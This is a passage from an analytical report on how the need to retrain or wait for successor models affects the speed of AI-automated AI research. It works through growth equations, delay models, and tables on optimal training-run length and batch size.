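In 57% of the simulated cases, one year brought at least three years of AI progress at the recent rate, and in 18% it brought at least ten. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the specific numbers.

The simulation allows for training time in two ways. Forethought says that the estimate of the initial jump already accounts for it. A variant of the simulation also adds 1 to N, on the reasoning that each time progress doubles in speed, the developer has to use one doubling of efficiency to shorten training instead of improving the model. This changes the results very little. Three years of progress happen within one year in 57% of cases with the correction and 56% without it, and ten years of progress happen within one year in 19% and 17%.

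The variant that corrects for slow training makes extreme outcomes slightly more likely because it also makes progress slow down more gradually when r is below 1. In about 40% of the cases, r is below 1 from the start, and in the others it falls below 1 later. With a starting value of 1.2, this happens after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling (own arithmetic). The correction changes how strongly progress accelerates, but better software still increases AI labour without delay.

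### Ten times the pace in about 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the research, AI progress would become ten times as fast after about 17 months. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three fields of AI research, so N is about 2.6. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The growth rate is ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software improvements alone are raising training efficiency. Adding up nine doublings gives the 17 months.

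The same equation reaches infinity after 19 months (own arithmetic), so the tenfold mark is close to the point where the equation stops making sense. Efficiency would have grown about 370-fold by the tenfold mark.

The calculation assumes that AI does all the research from the first day, that neither compute nor data limits progress, and that r stays constant. Its starting point is conservative because it uses today's pace of progress, whereas in Forethought's simulation the pace jumps about eightfold when AI takes over the research.

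Chan and colleagues give two reasons for treating AI labour as proportional to A. If A measures how cheaply a model runs, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Many improvements of this kind reach an existing model almost at once. If A measures how efficiently a model can be trained, doubling A lets the developer train a more capable one. They also assume that research labour rises in proportion here, but call this assumption questionable. Training the more capable model also takes time, which the equation leaves out. Their values for λ and β and the 4.5-month doubling time all come from studies of training efficiency, the kind of improvement for which the assumption of an immediate effect is least realistic.

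The value of λ, 1.40, is also surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and Chan and colleagues list this duplication among the things that could slow progress. The table uses their value of r and their 4.5-month first doubling, and changes only λ (own arithmetic).

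| λ | N | Months until the pace is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 (Chan and colleagues) | 2.6 | 17 |
| 1.0 | 3.6 | 23 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 37 |

Forethought uses 0.6 for λ and halves it to allow for the compute that experiments need. With Forethought's median values, N is 20 at the start of the simulation, although r is 1.2, not far below the 1.4 of Chan and colleagues. (The two values of N are only roughly comparable. Forethought counts software as doubled when it is as useful as having twice as many copies of the AI, and a doubling of training efficiency counts for about two of those.)

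It is also uncertain whether r is greater than 1. The three central estimates behind the averages lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one down to 0.38. Chan and colleagues point to errors in both directions. Training compute grew quickly in the years the estimates cover, so some of the measured progress may depend on compute growth, which would make the estimates of r too high for a fixed stock of chips. Most estimates also leave out post-training and better tools, which would make them too low.

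### Adding new training to old

The online case needs a second equation, because a better method adds only to new training (own notation). If E is the model's total effective compute and k is the amount of computation that goes into training each day, then

dE/dt = k · A

AI labour now depends on E instead of A, because the researchers are copies of the model as trained so far. The research equation becomes dA/dt = c · E^λ · A^(1−β).

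In its note on retraining, Forethought simulated the immediate and online cases in two spreadsheets. Both simulations start just after a developer has used 10²⁹ operations to train the first AI that can do all AI research. In the online case, half the chips do research and the other half keep training the same model. Forethought labels this spreadsheet "with retraining", although the developer never starts again from scratch.

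Forethought ran the pair with several values of N, then repeated some of these with an original training run of 30 days instead of 100. The table shows how many months each takes to reach infinity.

| N | Starting doubling time (months) | Immediate | Online, 100-day run | Online, 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 10 | not given |
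| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The online case takes 3 to 3.5 times as long as the immediate case with a 100-day training run, and 2 to 2.5 times as long with a 30-day run. Forethought concludes that, unless the parameters are very extreme, reaching infinity takes more than 10 months after a 100-day run or more than 7 months after a 30-day run.

N accounts for only part of the drop from 8 months to 1.3, because the starting doubling time also falls, from 1.4 months in the first row to 0.5 in the last. All the rows start from a very fast pace. For N = 3, the starting pace is a doubling every 35 days, about ten times as fast as Forethought's estimate of current progress.

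### Why old training holds the model back

In this report's reconstruction, the two online equations reproduce Forethought's results for N = 3 when λ = 1, β = 2/3, and research at its starting speed would double all past research effort in 60 days. Half of the chips would need 200 days to repeat the original training run, so each day of training adds 1/200 of the original total, multiplied by the current efficiency.

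| Day | Efficiency of the newest method | Effective compute (reconstruction) | Effective compute (Forethought) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 52 | 13 | 13 |

On day 60, the original run still makes up most of the model's effective compute. By day 200, about 12 of the 13 units come from new training, but the model has fallen further behind the newest methods. It would have 52 units if its original run had used the newest method throughout. The best methods are always the newest, so the model has had the least training with them. Most of the new training used methods that were out of date by day 200.

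A shorter original run reduces the loss because there is less old training to outweigh. If the original run took 30 days, half of the chips can match its total training in 60 days, even without better methods.

In the text of Forethought's note, effective compute and the AI's productivity grow 100-fold by day 200, but the note's table gives 1.3 × 10³⁰ operations, 13 times the starting amount. For day 100, the text gives a gain of more than threefold, while the table gives 2.5-fold. The reconstruction agrees with the table and reaches 100-fold only around day 285, so the text's 100-fold figure is probably a mistake. This doesn't seem to affect the months to infinity, since the reconstruction gives about 15 months for the online case, close to the published 16.

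### Does the division of compute explain the slowdown?

According to Forethought, all of the chips are used for research in the immediate spreadsheet, and half are in the online one. If so, some of the threefold slowdown would come from doing less research, not from the old training.

The published numbers suggest that research starts at the same pace in both spreadsheets, so the threefold slowdown seems to come from the way improvements reach the model. According to the note, efficiency takes 35 days to double in both if the workforce stays as it was on the first day. The reconstruction matches this pace with half of the chips on research, whereas with all of them a doubling would take about 18 days. The time to infinity also fits half of the chips better. Solving the equations exactly gives 4 months with half and 2 months with all, and Forethought's figure is 5 months. A spreadsheet that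 moves forward in steps runs somewhat behind an exact solution, which may explain the extra month.

That makes the comparison fair in one way but leaves half of the chips idle in the immediate case. The table compares the online case, which takes 454 days in the reconstruction, with three versions of the immediate case (own calculation).

| What the chips do in the immediate case | Days to infinity | How many times as long the online case takes |
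|---|---|---|
| Half do research, half do nothing | 120 | 3.8 |
| Half do research, half continue training | 97 | 4.7 |
| All do research | 60 | 7.6 |

A developer whose improvements needed no further training would presumably put all of its chips on research. The process takes more than seven times as long for a developer that relies on online improvements. Giving half of the chips to training accounts for a factor of two, and the old training accounts for the rest. Forethought's threefold figure therefore underestimates what a developer loses when improvements need further training.

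The equal division is also an assumption. A developer could put most of the chips on research at first and move them to training once better methods were available. That would probably shorten the 454 days, though the spreadsheets don't show by how much.

### The same threshold, but weaker acceleration

How much the online assumption slows progress in general can be worked out from the two equations (own derivation). Let g be the growth rate of effective compute, so that dE/dt = g · E. The training equation says that dE/dt is also k · A. Setting the two equal gives

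E = k · A / g

The faster progress is, the further the model falls behind the newest methods. If the growth rate doubles, the ratio of effective compute to efficiency halves, because the developer has half as much time to train with each new method before a better one arrives.

In the research equation, the growth rate of efficiency is c · E^λ · A^(−β). Once the original run no longer matters, the growth rates of efficiency and effective compute stay in a fixed ratio, so replacing E with k · A / g makes g^(1+λ) proportional to A^(λ−β). The pace therefore doubles after (1+λ)/(λ−β), or N · (1+λ), doublings of efficiency.

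Progress still accelerates whenever λ is greater than β, so the need for further training weakens the acceleration but doesn't prevent it. In Forethought's spreadsheets, where λ is 1, this need doubles N, the number of times efficiency has to double before the pace of progress doubles. If N would otherwise be 3, efficiency has to double six times, growing 64-fold instead of eightfold.

This assumption also changes the tenfold calculation of Chan and colleagues. Suppose a developer starts with a model trained for 100 days and, as in Forethought's spreadsheet, gives half of the chips to further training. With Chan and colleagues' exponents and starting pace, efficiency then improves at ten times the original rate after about 34 months instead of 17 (own calculation).

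After 4.5 months, effective compute has roughly doubled in both cases, partly because the online model also benefits from the additional training. The cases diverge later, because N rises from 2.6 to about 6.2. A developer watching only the first few months would have trouble telling which case applied.

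## What changes if improvements must wait for a successor?

As long as people do the research, waiting for a successor keeps models behind the newest methods by a constant amount. Once AI systems do the research, the wait also limits how quickly progress can speed up.

### A constant lag when people do the research

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that a new method takes six months to reach a working model. The model in use today then has the efficiency of the methods known six months ago. Efficiency grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, in half a year, so the newest methods are always about 1.7 times as efficient as those in the model. At 4.5 points per doubling of efficiency, this delay lowers the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 3.6 points (own arithmetic).

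The growth rate stays the same. A year from now, the methods and the model will both be three times as efficient as they are today. Cutting the wait from six months to three would bring a one-time gain of about 1.3-fold, and growth would then continue at the same rate.

In practice the lag rises and falls, because a model stays in service until its successor is ready. If a developer runs one six-month training run after another, each model is six months behind the newest methods when it enters service and twelve months behind when it leaves. The gap widens from 1.7-fold to threefold, then drops back when the successor takes over.

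### Embodied and disembodied progress

Economists faced the same question when studying factories. Disembodied progress, such as a better way to organise work, raises the output of every machine a firm already owns. Embodied progress comes only with new machines, so the firm has to invest to benefit from it. Early growth models included only disembodied progress. In 1960 Robert Solow built one in which all progress is embodied, so each machine keeps the technology of the year it was built.

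Edmund Phelps showed in 1962 that, for the same rate of technical progress, the economy's long-run growth rate is the same whether progress improves all machines or only new ones ("embodied" progress). With embodied progress, the machines in use lag behind the newest ones, but the lag stops growing once their average age settles. The effect of a burst of investment does differ, because with embodied progress it also modernises the stock of machines.

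An AI improvement that takes effect immediately is disembodied progress, and one that must wait for a successor is embodied progress. AI differs from the factory in two important ways. First, a firm runs old and new machines side by side, whereas an AI developer can replace its whole AI workforce with copies of a new model as soon as that model is ready. Second, AI may help invent its successor, but the machines in these growth models don't invent the next machines. Phelps's reassuring result depends on their not doing so, because it takes the rate of technical progress as given.

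### Burtsev's delay model

Burtsev adds the missing feedback. Capability, x, is on a logarithmic scale: it rises by about 0.69 whenever the cost of doing a fixed set of tasks equally well falls by half. The model's central equation, with some letters changed to avoid clashes with those used above, is

dx/dt = b · f(x(t)) · e^Φ(x(t−τ))

The left side is the pace of progress. On the right, b is the pace that research would have today without help from improving AI. The factor f(x) shrinks as capability rises, because the remaining problems are harder. The last factor is the boost from AI. It depends on capability at time t−τ, because the systems doing research today include only improvements found at least τ ago.

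Two numbers describe how these factors respond to a small rise in capability. The hardening rate σ is the proportional fall in f per unit of x. The feedback strength γ is the proportional rise in research productivity per unit of x. Burtsev treats γ as the product of the gain that better AI could bring and the fraction of that gain that survives the whole development process. That fraction falls when AI-generated ideas fail their tests or never reach the next model. Human review needn't lower it if the reviewers keep up.

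The ratio of the two is what Burtsev calls the recursive reproduction number, R = γ/σ, by analogy with the number of people whom one infected person infects. To see what it does, suppose that a developer gets slightly ahead of its expected course, by an amount ξ (xi). If v is the current pace of progress, the lead changes as

dξ/dt = −vσ · ξ(t) + vγ · ξ(t−τ)

The lead shrinks because the developer has reached harder problems sooner, and it grows because the developer's AI is better than it would have been. But the AI at work now benefits only from the lead that existed τ ago. If the lead grows at a steady rate s, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−sτ) at that time, so

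s + vσ = vγ · e^(−sτ)

At the threshold between growing and shrinking, s is zero. The exponential is then 1 for any τ, and the equation holds only if γ = σ, so the length of the wait doesn't affect the threshold. If γ is larger than σ, the right side is larger than the left at s = 0. As s increases, the left side rises and the right side falls until they are equal at a positive growth rate. A longer wait lowers that rate, but the lead still grows.

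Dividing the equation by vσ gives the other main result:

1 + s/(vσ) = R · e^(−sτ)

The left side exceeds 1 whenever the lead is growing, so s must be below ln(R)/τ. Faster research (a larger v) brings s closer to this limit but never past it. The developer can raise the limit only by strengthening the feedback relative to the hardening or by shortening the wait.

### What the ceiling means for the growth equation

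The same delay can go into the growth equation for AI research. Efficiency at time t−τ then determines how much AI labour there is, while the difficulty of finding the next idea depends on what researchers know now:

dA/dt = c · A(t−τ)^λ · A(t)^(1−β)

A 1% rise in efficiency eventually raises research output by λ%, but it immediately lowers the growth rate by β% because ideas become harder to find. Burtsev's γ is therefore λ and σ is β, so R = λ/β, which equals r, the returns to research (own derivation). This means the condition for acceleration is the same with or without a delay.

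If r = 1.5, with λ = 1 and β = 2/3, the growth rate can't exceed ln(1.5)/τ, so a lead takes at least 1.7 times the delay to double. That minimum is 5.1 months for a three-month delay and 1.7 months for a one-month delay. The table shows how long a small lead takes to double, for example from 1% to 2%, at various speeds of progress (own arithmetic).

| Pace of progress | No delay | 1-month delay | 3-month delay |
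|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency triples every year | 23 months | 25 months | 29 months |
| 10 times that pace | 2.3 months | 4.2 months | 7.7 months |
| 100 times that pace | 0.2 months | 2.0 months | 5.4 months |
| Limit as the pace rises further | 0 | 1.7 months | 5.1 months |

At the pace in the top row, a three-month wait makes little difference because harder ideas and slow research already limit the lead. At 100 times that pace, the wait is almost the only thing that matters. A forecaster who fitted the model to data from the slow period would therefore learn little about how the delay affects the fast one. Burtsev makes a similar point about the threshold R = 1. A system that has just passed it amplifies so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary acceleration.

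### Fast progress within the ceiling

The ceiling limits how fast a lead can grow, so progress can still be very fast. In his simulations, Burtsev fixes the delay at half a year and varies only the strength of the feedback. He sets artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broad competence across many tasks, at x = 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8, and the limit of the current research paradigm at 1. Without feedback, simulated progress takes 24 years to reach AGI and 72 more to reach superintelligence.

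With the strongest feedback he tries, AGI takes 4.5 years and superintelligence only 0.45 years more. This second interval is shorter than the delay, so discoveries made after AGI don't have time to improve the systems doing the research before superintelligence arrives. Those systems therefore all have less than AGI-level capability. With weak feedback, just strong enough to push R above 1 for a while, the interval is still almost 12 years.

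These figures aren't forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys in which experts put AGI around 2050 and had no measurements for estimating the feedback, the delay or how much harder ideas get. The simulations show that acceleration can end by itself. As x approaches the limit, ideas get harder without bound, and R falls below 1 again however short the wait is. A new research paradigm could move the limit outward and start another episode of acceleration.

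### No infinity with a fixed wait

If r is greater than 1, the growth equation without a delay reaches infinity at a finite date, but a fixed delay prevents this. Ord shows this for equations in which the speed of improvement depends only on how capable the AI was one delay earlier. In the equation above, known methods also immediately affect the difficulty of the next discovery, so it needs a slightly different argument (own derivation).

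Let v now be the growth rate of efficiency, c · A(t−τ)^λ · A(t)^(−β). AI labour grows at λ times the growth rate of one delay ago, and difficulty grows at β times the present growth rate. The growth rate v therefore itself changes at the proportional rate

λ · v(t−τ) − β · v(t)

This is positive only while v(t) is smaller than r · v(t−τ), so progress can speed up only while it is less than r times as fast as it was one delay earlier. The highest pace reached so far can therefore rise by at most a factor of r with each delay. After ten delays it can be at most r¹⁰ times its starting value, which is large but finite, so efficiency is also finite.

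The argument holds only if β is positive, meaning that ideas get harder to find. If β were negative, so that each idea made the next one easier to find, the equation could reach infinity even with a workforce that never improved, and waiting for successors wouldn't prevent it.

In the long run the pace approaches this limit. Each delay, or generation, then produces roughly r times as many doublings of efficiency as the one before, so the logarithm of A also grows by a factor of about r per generation. This is far faster than exponential growth, in which the number of doublings per generation stays the same.

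### Seven generations worked out

A numerical solution shows how long the approach takes if λ = 1 and β = 2/3 as before, the starting pace would double efficiency in 30 days, and the delay is 90 days. AI takes over the research on day 0, and the first improved systems start work on day 90 (own calculation).

| Day | Growth in efficiency since day 0 | Doublings in the last 90 days | Current doubling time |
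|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 30 days |
| 90 | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 72 days |
| 180 | 13-fold | 1.8 | 45 days |
| 270 | 60-fold | 2.2 | 36 days |
| 360 | 420-fold | 2.8 | 28 days |
| 450 | 5,300-fold | 3.7 | 22 days |
| 540 | 150,000-fold | 4.8 | 16 days |
| 630 | 15 million-fold | 6.6 | 12 days |

With the delay, efficiency reaches 1,000 times its starting level on about day 393 rather than day 117. It also stays finite, whereas without the delay it would become infinite on day 130.

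Progress slows at first. For 90 days the same AI systems work on increasingly hard problems, and the doubling time rises from 30 days to 72. The pace doesn't return to its starting level until about day 340. This slowdown comes partly from the assumption that AI takes over all the research at once. If AI had taken over gradually, better systems would already have been in development on day 0.

The number of doublings per generation rises by 36% between the last two rows, still short of the 50% that r = 1.5 allows. By then, efficiency has grown 15 million-fold, which may be more than any real technology can achieve. The factor r is therefore best treated as an upper limit on acceleration, since a real system would probably run into some other obstacle before approaching that limit.

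A delay also changes the calculation by Chan and colleagues, who found that research done entirely by AI would become ten times as fast after about 17 months. Their r is about 1.39, so the pace can rise by at most 39% per delay, and a tenfold increase needs at least seven delays, or 21 months if each lasts three months. Working through the equation gives roughly 37 months with a three-month wait, about 23 with a one-month wait, and 15 with no wait (own approximate calculation, which assumes that the AI workforce was already improving at the starting pace). Chan and colleagues get 17 months rather than 15 because they add up whole doublings.

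### Training every model from scratch

A fixed delay is still a generous version of the successor-only assumption, because every method takes effect exactly τ after its discovery. A developer that trains one model at a time must choose its methods when a run starts, so it can't use a method discovered a day later until the next run.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) gives no results from Ege Erdil's from-scratch version of its spreadsheet, so this report uses its own simple calculation. The numbers are the same as in the last table, but the developer starts a new 90-day run on the day the old one ends, always with the best methods known at that point. The run that starts on day 0 can't use any later discovery, so the model it produces on day 90 is no better than the one it replaces.

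The first better model arrives on day 180. By then efficiency has grown 7-fold, compared with 13-fold under the fixed delay. By day 540 it has grown about 2,200-fold instead of 150,000-fold. A model's methods are 90 days old when it starts work and 180 days old when it retires. In the long run, the number of doublings per run takes two training runs to grow by a factor of r, instead of one.

The contrast is larger with the starting values in Forethought's spreadsheet, where a training run as large as the original takes 200 days on half of the chips. If the developer trains every new model from scratch at that size, efficiency grows about 230-fold in 600 days. If it instead kept training the same model, efficiency would reach infinity by day 454. These figures probably overstate how much starting over slows progress, because a real developer would be unlikely to keep using 200-day runs while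 its methods improved so quickly.

### Ord's generation time

Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time, and argues that modellers have neglected it. His example is a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. The sound gets louder in steps, one for each trip from the speaker back to the microphone. When they are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second and a smooth curve describes the increase well enough, but steps in AI development can last months.

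If progress comes in steps that each add a finite amount, capability can reach infinity by a certain date only if infinitely many steps occur before then. Ord proves that this requires the generation times to shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, and the gains to add up to more than any limit. If both conditions hold, capability reaches infinity at a finite date.

The gains per generation hardly need to be large for capability to grow without limit in a finite time, provided the generations shorten fast enough. If the first generation lasts a year and each later one lasts half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years, and adding the same fixed amount of capability in each is enough. If the generations instead last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit, so no gain per generation is large enough, even if each generation multiplies the current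 capability C by 2^C.

Ray Solomonoff described a loop of the first kind in 1985, which Ord retells. If AI did all the work of making computers faster, and ran on those computers, each doubling of computer speed would halve the time until the next. If the first doubling took two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, speed would reach infinity in four years. This happens because faster chips shorten each pass through the loop. If an AI researcher still has to wait three months for its successor, being smarter doesn't shorten the loop.

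This is also why a falling doubling time isn't evidence of an approaching infinity. In the table of seven generations, the doubling time falls from 72 days to 12 and would keep falling towards zero, even though every generation takes 90 days. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training by reinforcement learning, since capability scores alone don't include them.

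He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero, because each kind of improvement seems to need some minimum time. He expects growth to speed up while AI shortens the loop, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the loop is as short as it can get, and then level off. The steady phase depends on each generation improving the AI by the same percentage. If r is above 1 in the growth equation, generations of fixed length bring increasingly large percentage improvements, so progress would keep accelerating during that phase too, by at most a factor of r per generation.

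### Does retraining block acceleration?

Forethought concludes that retraining slows the acceleration in a software intelligence explosion but doesn't stop it. It is responding to people who object that the loop can't speed up, however good the ideas are, because training a leading model takes months.

The argument for adding 1 to N is that improving the software and retraining the AI happen one after the other, and one doubling of efficiency is used to halve the computation, and therefore the time, that training takes. Forethought estimates, very roughly, that N is five without this correction. Adding 1 raises N to six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

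Accounting for retraining matters more if acceleration would otherwise be extreme. If one doubling of software would otherwise be enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings, and acceleration would take twice as long.

Treating the steps as strictly sequential probably overstates how much retraining slows progress, because researchers can keep working while a model trains. Other assumptions understate the slowdown. Halving the computation halves the training time only if the developer can still spread the work over all its chips, and Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow progress much more if it can't. The argument also implies that training time can keep halving forever. In the delay equation, this means τ shrinks in step with the rising pace, which satisfies Ord's condition and makes the infinity possible again.

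The 20% also looks far too small next to Forethought's spreadsheets, in which further training makes the process two to three and a half times as long. The explanation given is that the spreadsheets assume AI takes over the research suddenly, when training runs still last 100 days even though software already improves about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025. If AI takes over gradually, developers have reason to shorten their runs along the way, so the wait for a new model is already short when the fastest phase begins. The objection is therefore stronger if the takeover is more sudden.

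The objection is wrong about whether progress accelerates, because Burtsev's threshold and the growth equation both give the same condition for any fixed delay. It does rule out reaching infinity in finite time, unless the delay can shrink towards zero. It also rules out explosions that take only a few months, as long as training takes months too. With r = 1.5, a three-month wait allows the pace to grow at most fivefold in a year, since 1.5⁴ is about 5. A one-month wait raises the limit to 130-fold, and a wait of 13.3 days, the time the K2 Team needed for post-training, raises it to more than 60,000-fold (own arithmetic). With waits that short, the objection no longer rules out anything that forecasters seriously propose, and the limits on computation and efficiency would stop the acceleration first.

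## How short can the wait for a new model become?

A developer that starts a training run earlier has more time to train but uses older methods. The best length for a run balances training time against better methods, and it gets shorter as methods improve faster.

### The best length for a run

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, analysed this choice for a developer that wants the strongest possible model by a fixed date. In the version that fits a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays the same, only software improves, and the developer has to keep the method it chose on the first day. A run that starts at time S and ends at time T then has an effective compute proportional to

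A(S) · (T − S)

Starting slightly later raises A(S) at the growth rate of efficiency, g, but leaves less time. The gain and the loss cancel when g · (T − S) = 1, so the best length is

L = 1/g

The best length for a training run is 1.44 times the time efficiency takes to double. That is 10.9 months if efficiency triples every year, 6.7 months if it grows sixfold a year, and 44 days if it doubles every month (own arithmetic). When progress is accelerating, the same rule applies, using the growth rate on the day the run starts.

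The table compares training runs that use the same chips and end on the same day, assuming that efficiency triples every year (own arithmetic). One unit is a month of training with the methods known two years before that end date.

| Start before the deadline | Efficiency of the method | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1 | 24 |
| 12 months | 3 | 36 |
| 10.9 months | 3.3 | 36.2 |
| 6 months | 5.2 | 31 |
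| 3 months | 6.8 | 21 |
| 1 month | 8.2 | 8 |

Training for somewhat less than the best length loses fairly little effective compute. A run half as long as the best one still gets 82% of its effective compute and scores about 1.3 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A three-month run gets 57%. Sevilla and colleagues treat their estimate of the best length as an upper limit, because hardware failures, bugs and uncertainty about future methods all favour shorter runs.

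A developer whose models do research has another reason to keep runs short, because a long run keeps the old model at work for longer. Suppose the developer trains one model after another without a break, and each model does research while its successor trains. While a model is in service, its methods are on average one and a half run lengths old. The run length that gives the best researcher on average is two thirds of 1/g, or just under one doubling time (own derivation, averaging effective compute on a logarithmic scale). That is 7.3 months if efficiency triples every year, and 29 days if it doubles every month.

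### Better chips and growing budgets

In the 2022 report, the developer also has to decide when to buy its chips. The computation a dollar buys was doubling every 2.46 years, so if nothing else improves, the best training run lasts 3.6 years. Sevilla and colleagues then added software progress, which they assumed to be 1.7-fold a year, and growth in training spending, which was 2.8-fold a year.

| What improves | Can new chips join the run? | Best length |
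|---|---|---|
| Chips | Makes no difference | 3.6 years |
| Chips and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Chips and software | Makes no difference | 1.2 years |
| Chips, software and budgets | Yes | 10.2 months |
| Chips, software and budgets | No | 6.5 months |

Growing budgets shorten the best run only if the developer has to buy all its chips at the start. If it can add chips later, it benefits from the extra money without having to wait for it. Epoch added the case with 10.2 months in May 2026. New chips can join the run in that case, but the method stays as it was on the first day. (Parts of the report's text still give about 2.5 months for the shortest case, a figure from before a correction in 2023.)

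The software estimate came from image recognition and is now too low for language models. In a 2025 update, Epoch AI assumed that software improves threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, and got 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Epoch AI left out growing budgets because developers can add chips to a run with some engineering effort. If software improves threefold a year, the May 2026 case falls from 10.2 months to 6.7 (own arithmetic).

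### Upgrading the method during the run

The answer reverses if the developer can switch to better methods during the run. Each day of training then uses the newest method, and effective compute is the sum of A over the days from S to T. An earlier start only adds days to that sum, so software progress no longer gives a reason to wait. In the example, the run that starts 24 months before the deadline reaches 87 units instead of 24, and the one that starts six months before reaches 42 instead of 31 (own arithmetic).

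Starting a run very early adds little effective compute, though. The last 1/g of the run, 10.9 months in the example, supplies 63% of what an endlessly long run would have.

The reversal for budgets in the table has the same cause. Chips are different, because a developer can't spend the same money again when better ones come out. This still limits the best length of a run if the method can change during the run, but in the May 2026 case that length rises from 10.2 months to about two years (own derivation, with the growth rates of 2022).

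Sevilla and colleagues assume that the method is more or less fixed once training begins. Readers objected that developers regularly save a model's weights and can resume training from them with a better method. The K2 Team's change of data mixture and the surgeries on OpenAI Five show that this works for some improvements. But a resumed model may run poorly on new chips if its layers were sized for an older generation, and an early mistake in training may do damage that later training doesn't repair. The rule L = 1/g is therefore most useful for improvements that need a new model, such as a new architecture.

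If a developer keeps upgrading a single training run, the wait for a better AI researcher depends on how often the developer post-trains a copy of the unfinished model, not on how long the run lasts.

### Do developers choose run lengths this way?

*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, which came out of a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch researchers and Harvard students, tested the model on 95 past training runs. The longest run lasted six months, exceeding only the strictest limit (5.4 months, based on the estimate of software progress at the time).

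But developers don't appear to have weighed an earlier start against better chips. The average run used chips that were 2.5 years out of date, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. If waiting brings better hardware, longer runs should have used worse chips than shorter ones from the same year, but they didn't. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that they don't plan around future hardware or software because both are too hard to predict. They also said that OpenAI had changed the hardware partway through training GPT-4, and that researchers sometimes switch to a new method during a run. The post states with over 95% confidence that the model doesn't describe how developers chose run lengths in the past.

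This is good evidence against the hardware part of the model. New chips come out only every one or two years, so a developer planning a run of a few months usually gains nothing by waiting. It is weaker evidence about software, which improves in smaller, more frequent steps. The model is also hard to test because training for half the best length reduces a developer's effective compute by only 18%.

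In a reply to the post, a member of Epoch agreed that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. But he expected a limit of about a year to hold as long as chips and algorithms keep improving as fast as they have recently.

### Shortening a run with more chips or less computation

Sevilla and colleagues note that a developer renting a small share of the available chips would wait as long as possible and then train briefly on many chips. A developer that owns a large fleet can do something similar. It could use all its chips for research for 50 days and then all of them for training for 50 days, instead of splitting them evenly between the two for 100 days. The training run would get the same amount of computation, but its methods would be only half as old when the model is ready (own example). But research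 would stop while the model trains, and if λ is below 1, doing the research in half the time would also waste some of it on duplicated work.

The other way to shorten training is to use less computation. Forethought assumes this when it adds 1 to N, because halving the training time uses up one doubling of efficiency. The time to infinity is proportional to N, so at the same starting pace this correction multiplies it by (N + 1)/N, which gives the 20% delay for N = 5 and the doubling for N = 1. Forethought thinks N could be as low as 2 or higher than 10, so the delay could be anywhere from 50% to less than 10%.

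In the growth equation, this correction is too small (own derivation), because it leaves out that researchers also have to find the additional doubling, and that finding it makes the next idea harder to find. With N = 5, λ = 1 and β = 0.8, six doublings of efficiency, one of which goes into a shorter run, double effective compute five times and make research labour 32 times as large. But the six doublings also make ideas about 28 times as hard to find, so the pace rises by only 15%. It takes ten doublings of efficiency for the pace to double.

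In general, the pace doubles after N · (1 + λ) doublings, the same number as for a developer that keeps training one model. With λ = 0.6 and N = 5, this means eight doublings, a 60% delay. Forethought's N + 1 is right only if ideas don't get harder to find at all (β = 0). But its note also leaves out cheaper inference and better post-training, which could speed up progress without new pretraining.

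### Why Forethought's spreadsheets show a threefold delay

For N = 3, adding 1 to N predicts that the process takes a third longer, but in Forethought's spreadsheets it takes about three times as long. Forethought attributes the difference to the spreadsheets starting from a 100-day training run that nobody has shortened yet.

We calculated the size of this effect by varying the original run in the two online equations, with λ = 1 and β = 2/3. If improvements took effect immediately, efficiency would reach infinity after 120 days.

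| Original training run | Days to infinity | Compared with immediate improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 454 | 3.8 times as long |
| 30 days | 266 | 2.2 times as long |
| 24 days | 240 | 2 times as long |
| N + 1 correction | 160 | 1.3 times as long |

If the developer had shortened its runs in step with progress all along, the original run would have taken about 24 days. So Forethought's explanation accounts for the drop from 3.8 to 2. The remaining drop, from 2 to 1.3, comes from the harder ideas that the N + 1 correction leaves out.

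### Batch size

Using less computation shortens a run only if the chips can still share the work. Training is a series of steps, and each step has to finish adjusting the weights before the next begins. The batch size is the number of tokens the model processes in one step. A larger batch means fewer steps, and a developer can spread it over more chips.

This works only up to a point. The model estimates from each batch how its weights should change, and beyond a certain size the estimate is already so good that more tokens hardly improve it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, quote a formula in which the progress made in one step is proportional to

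1 / (1 + b₀/b)

Here b is the batch size and b₀ is the critical batch size. A batch of the critical size gives half as much progress per step as an infinitely large one would. Doubling the batch size raises that fraction to two thirds, so the developer uses twice the computation in each step for only a third more progress.

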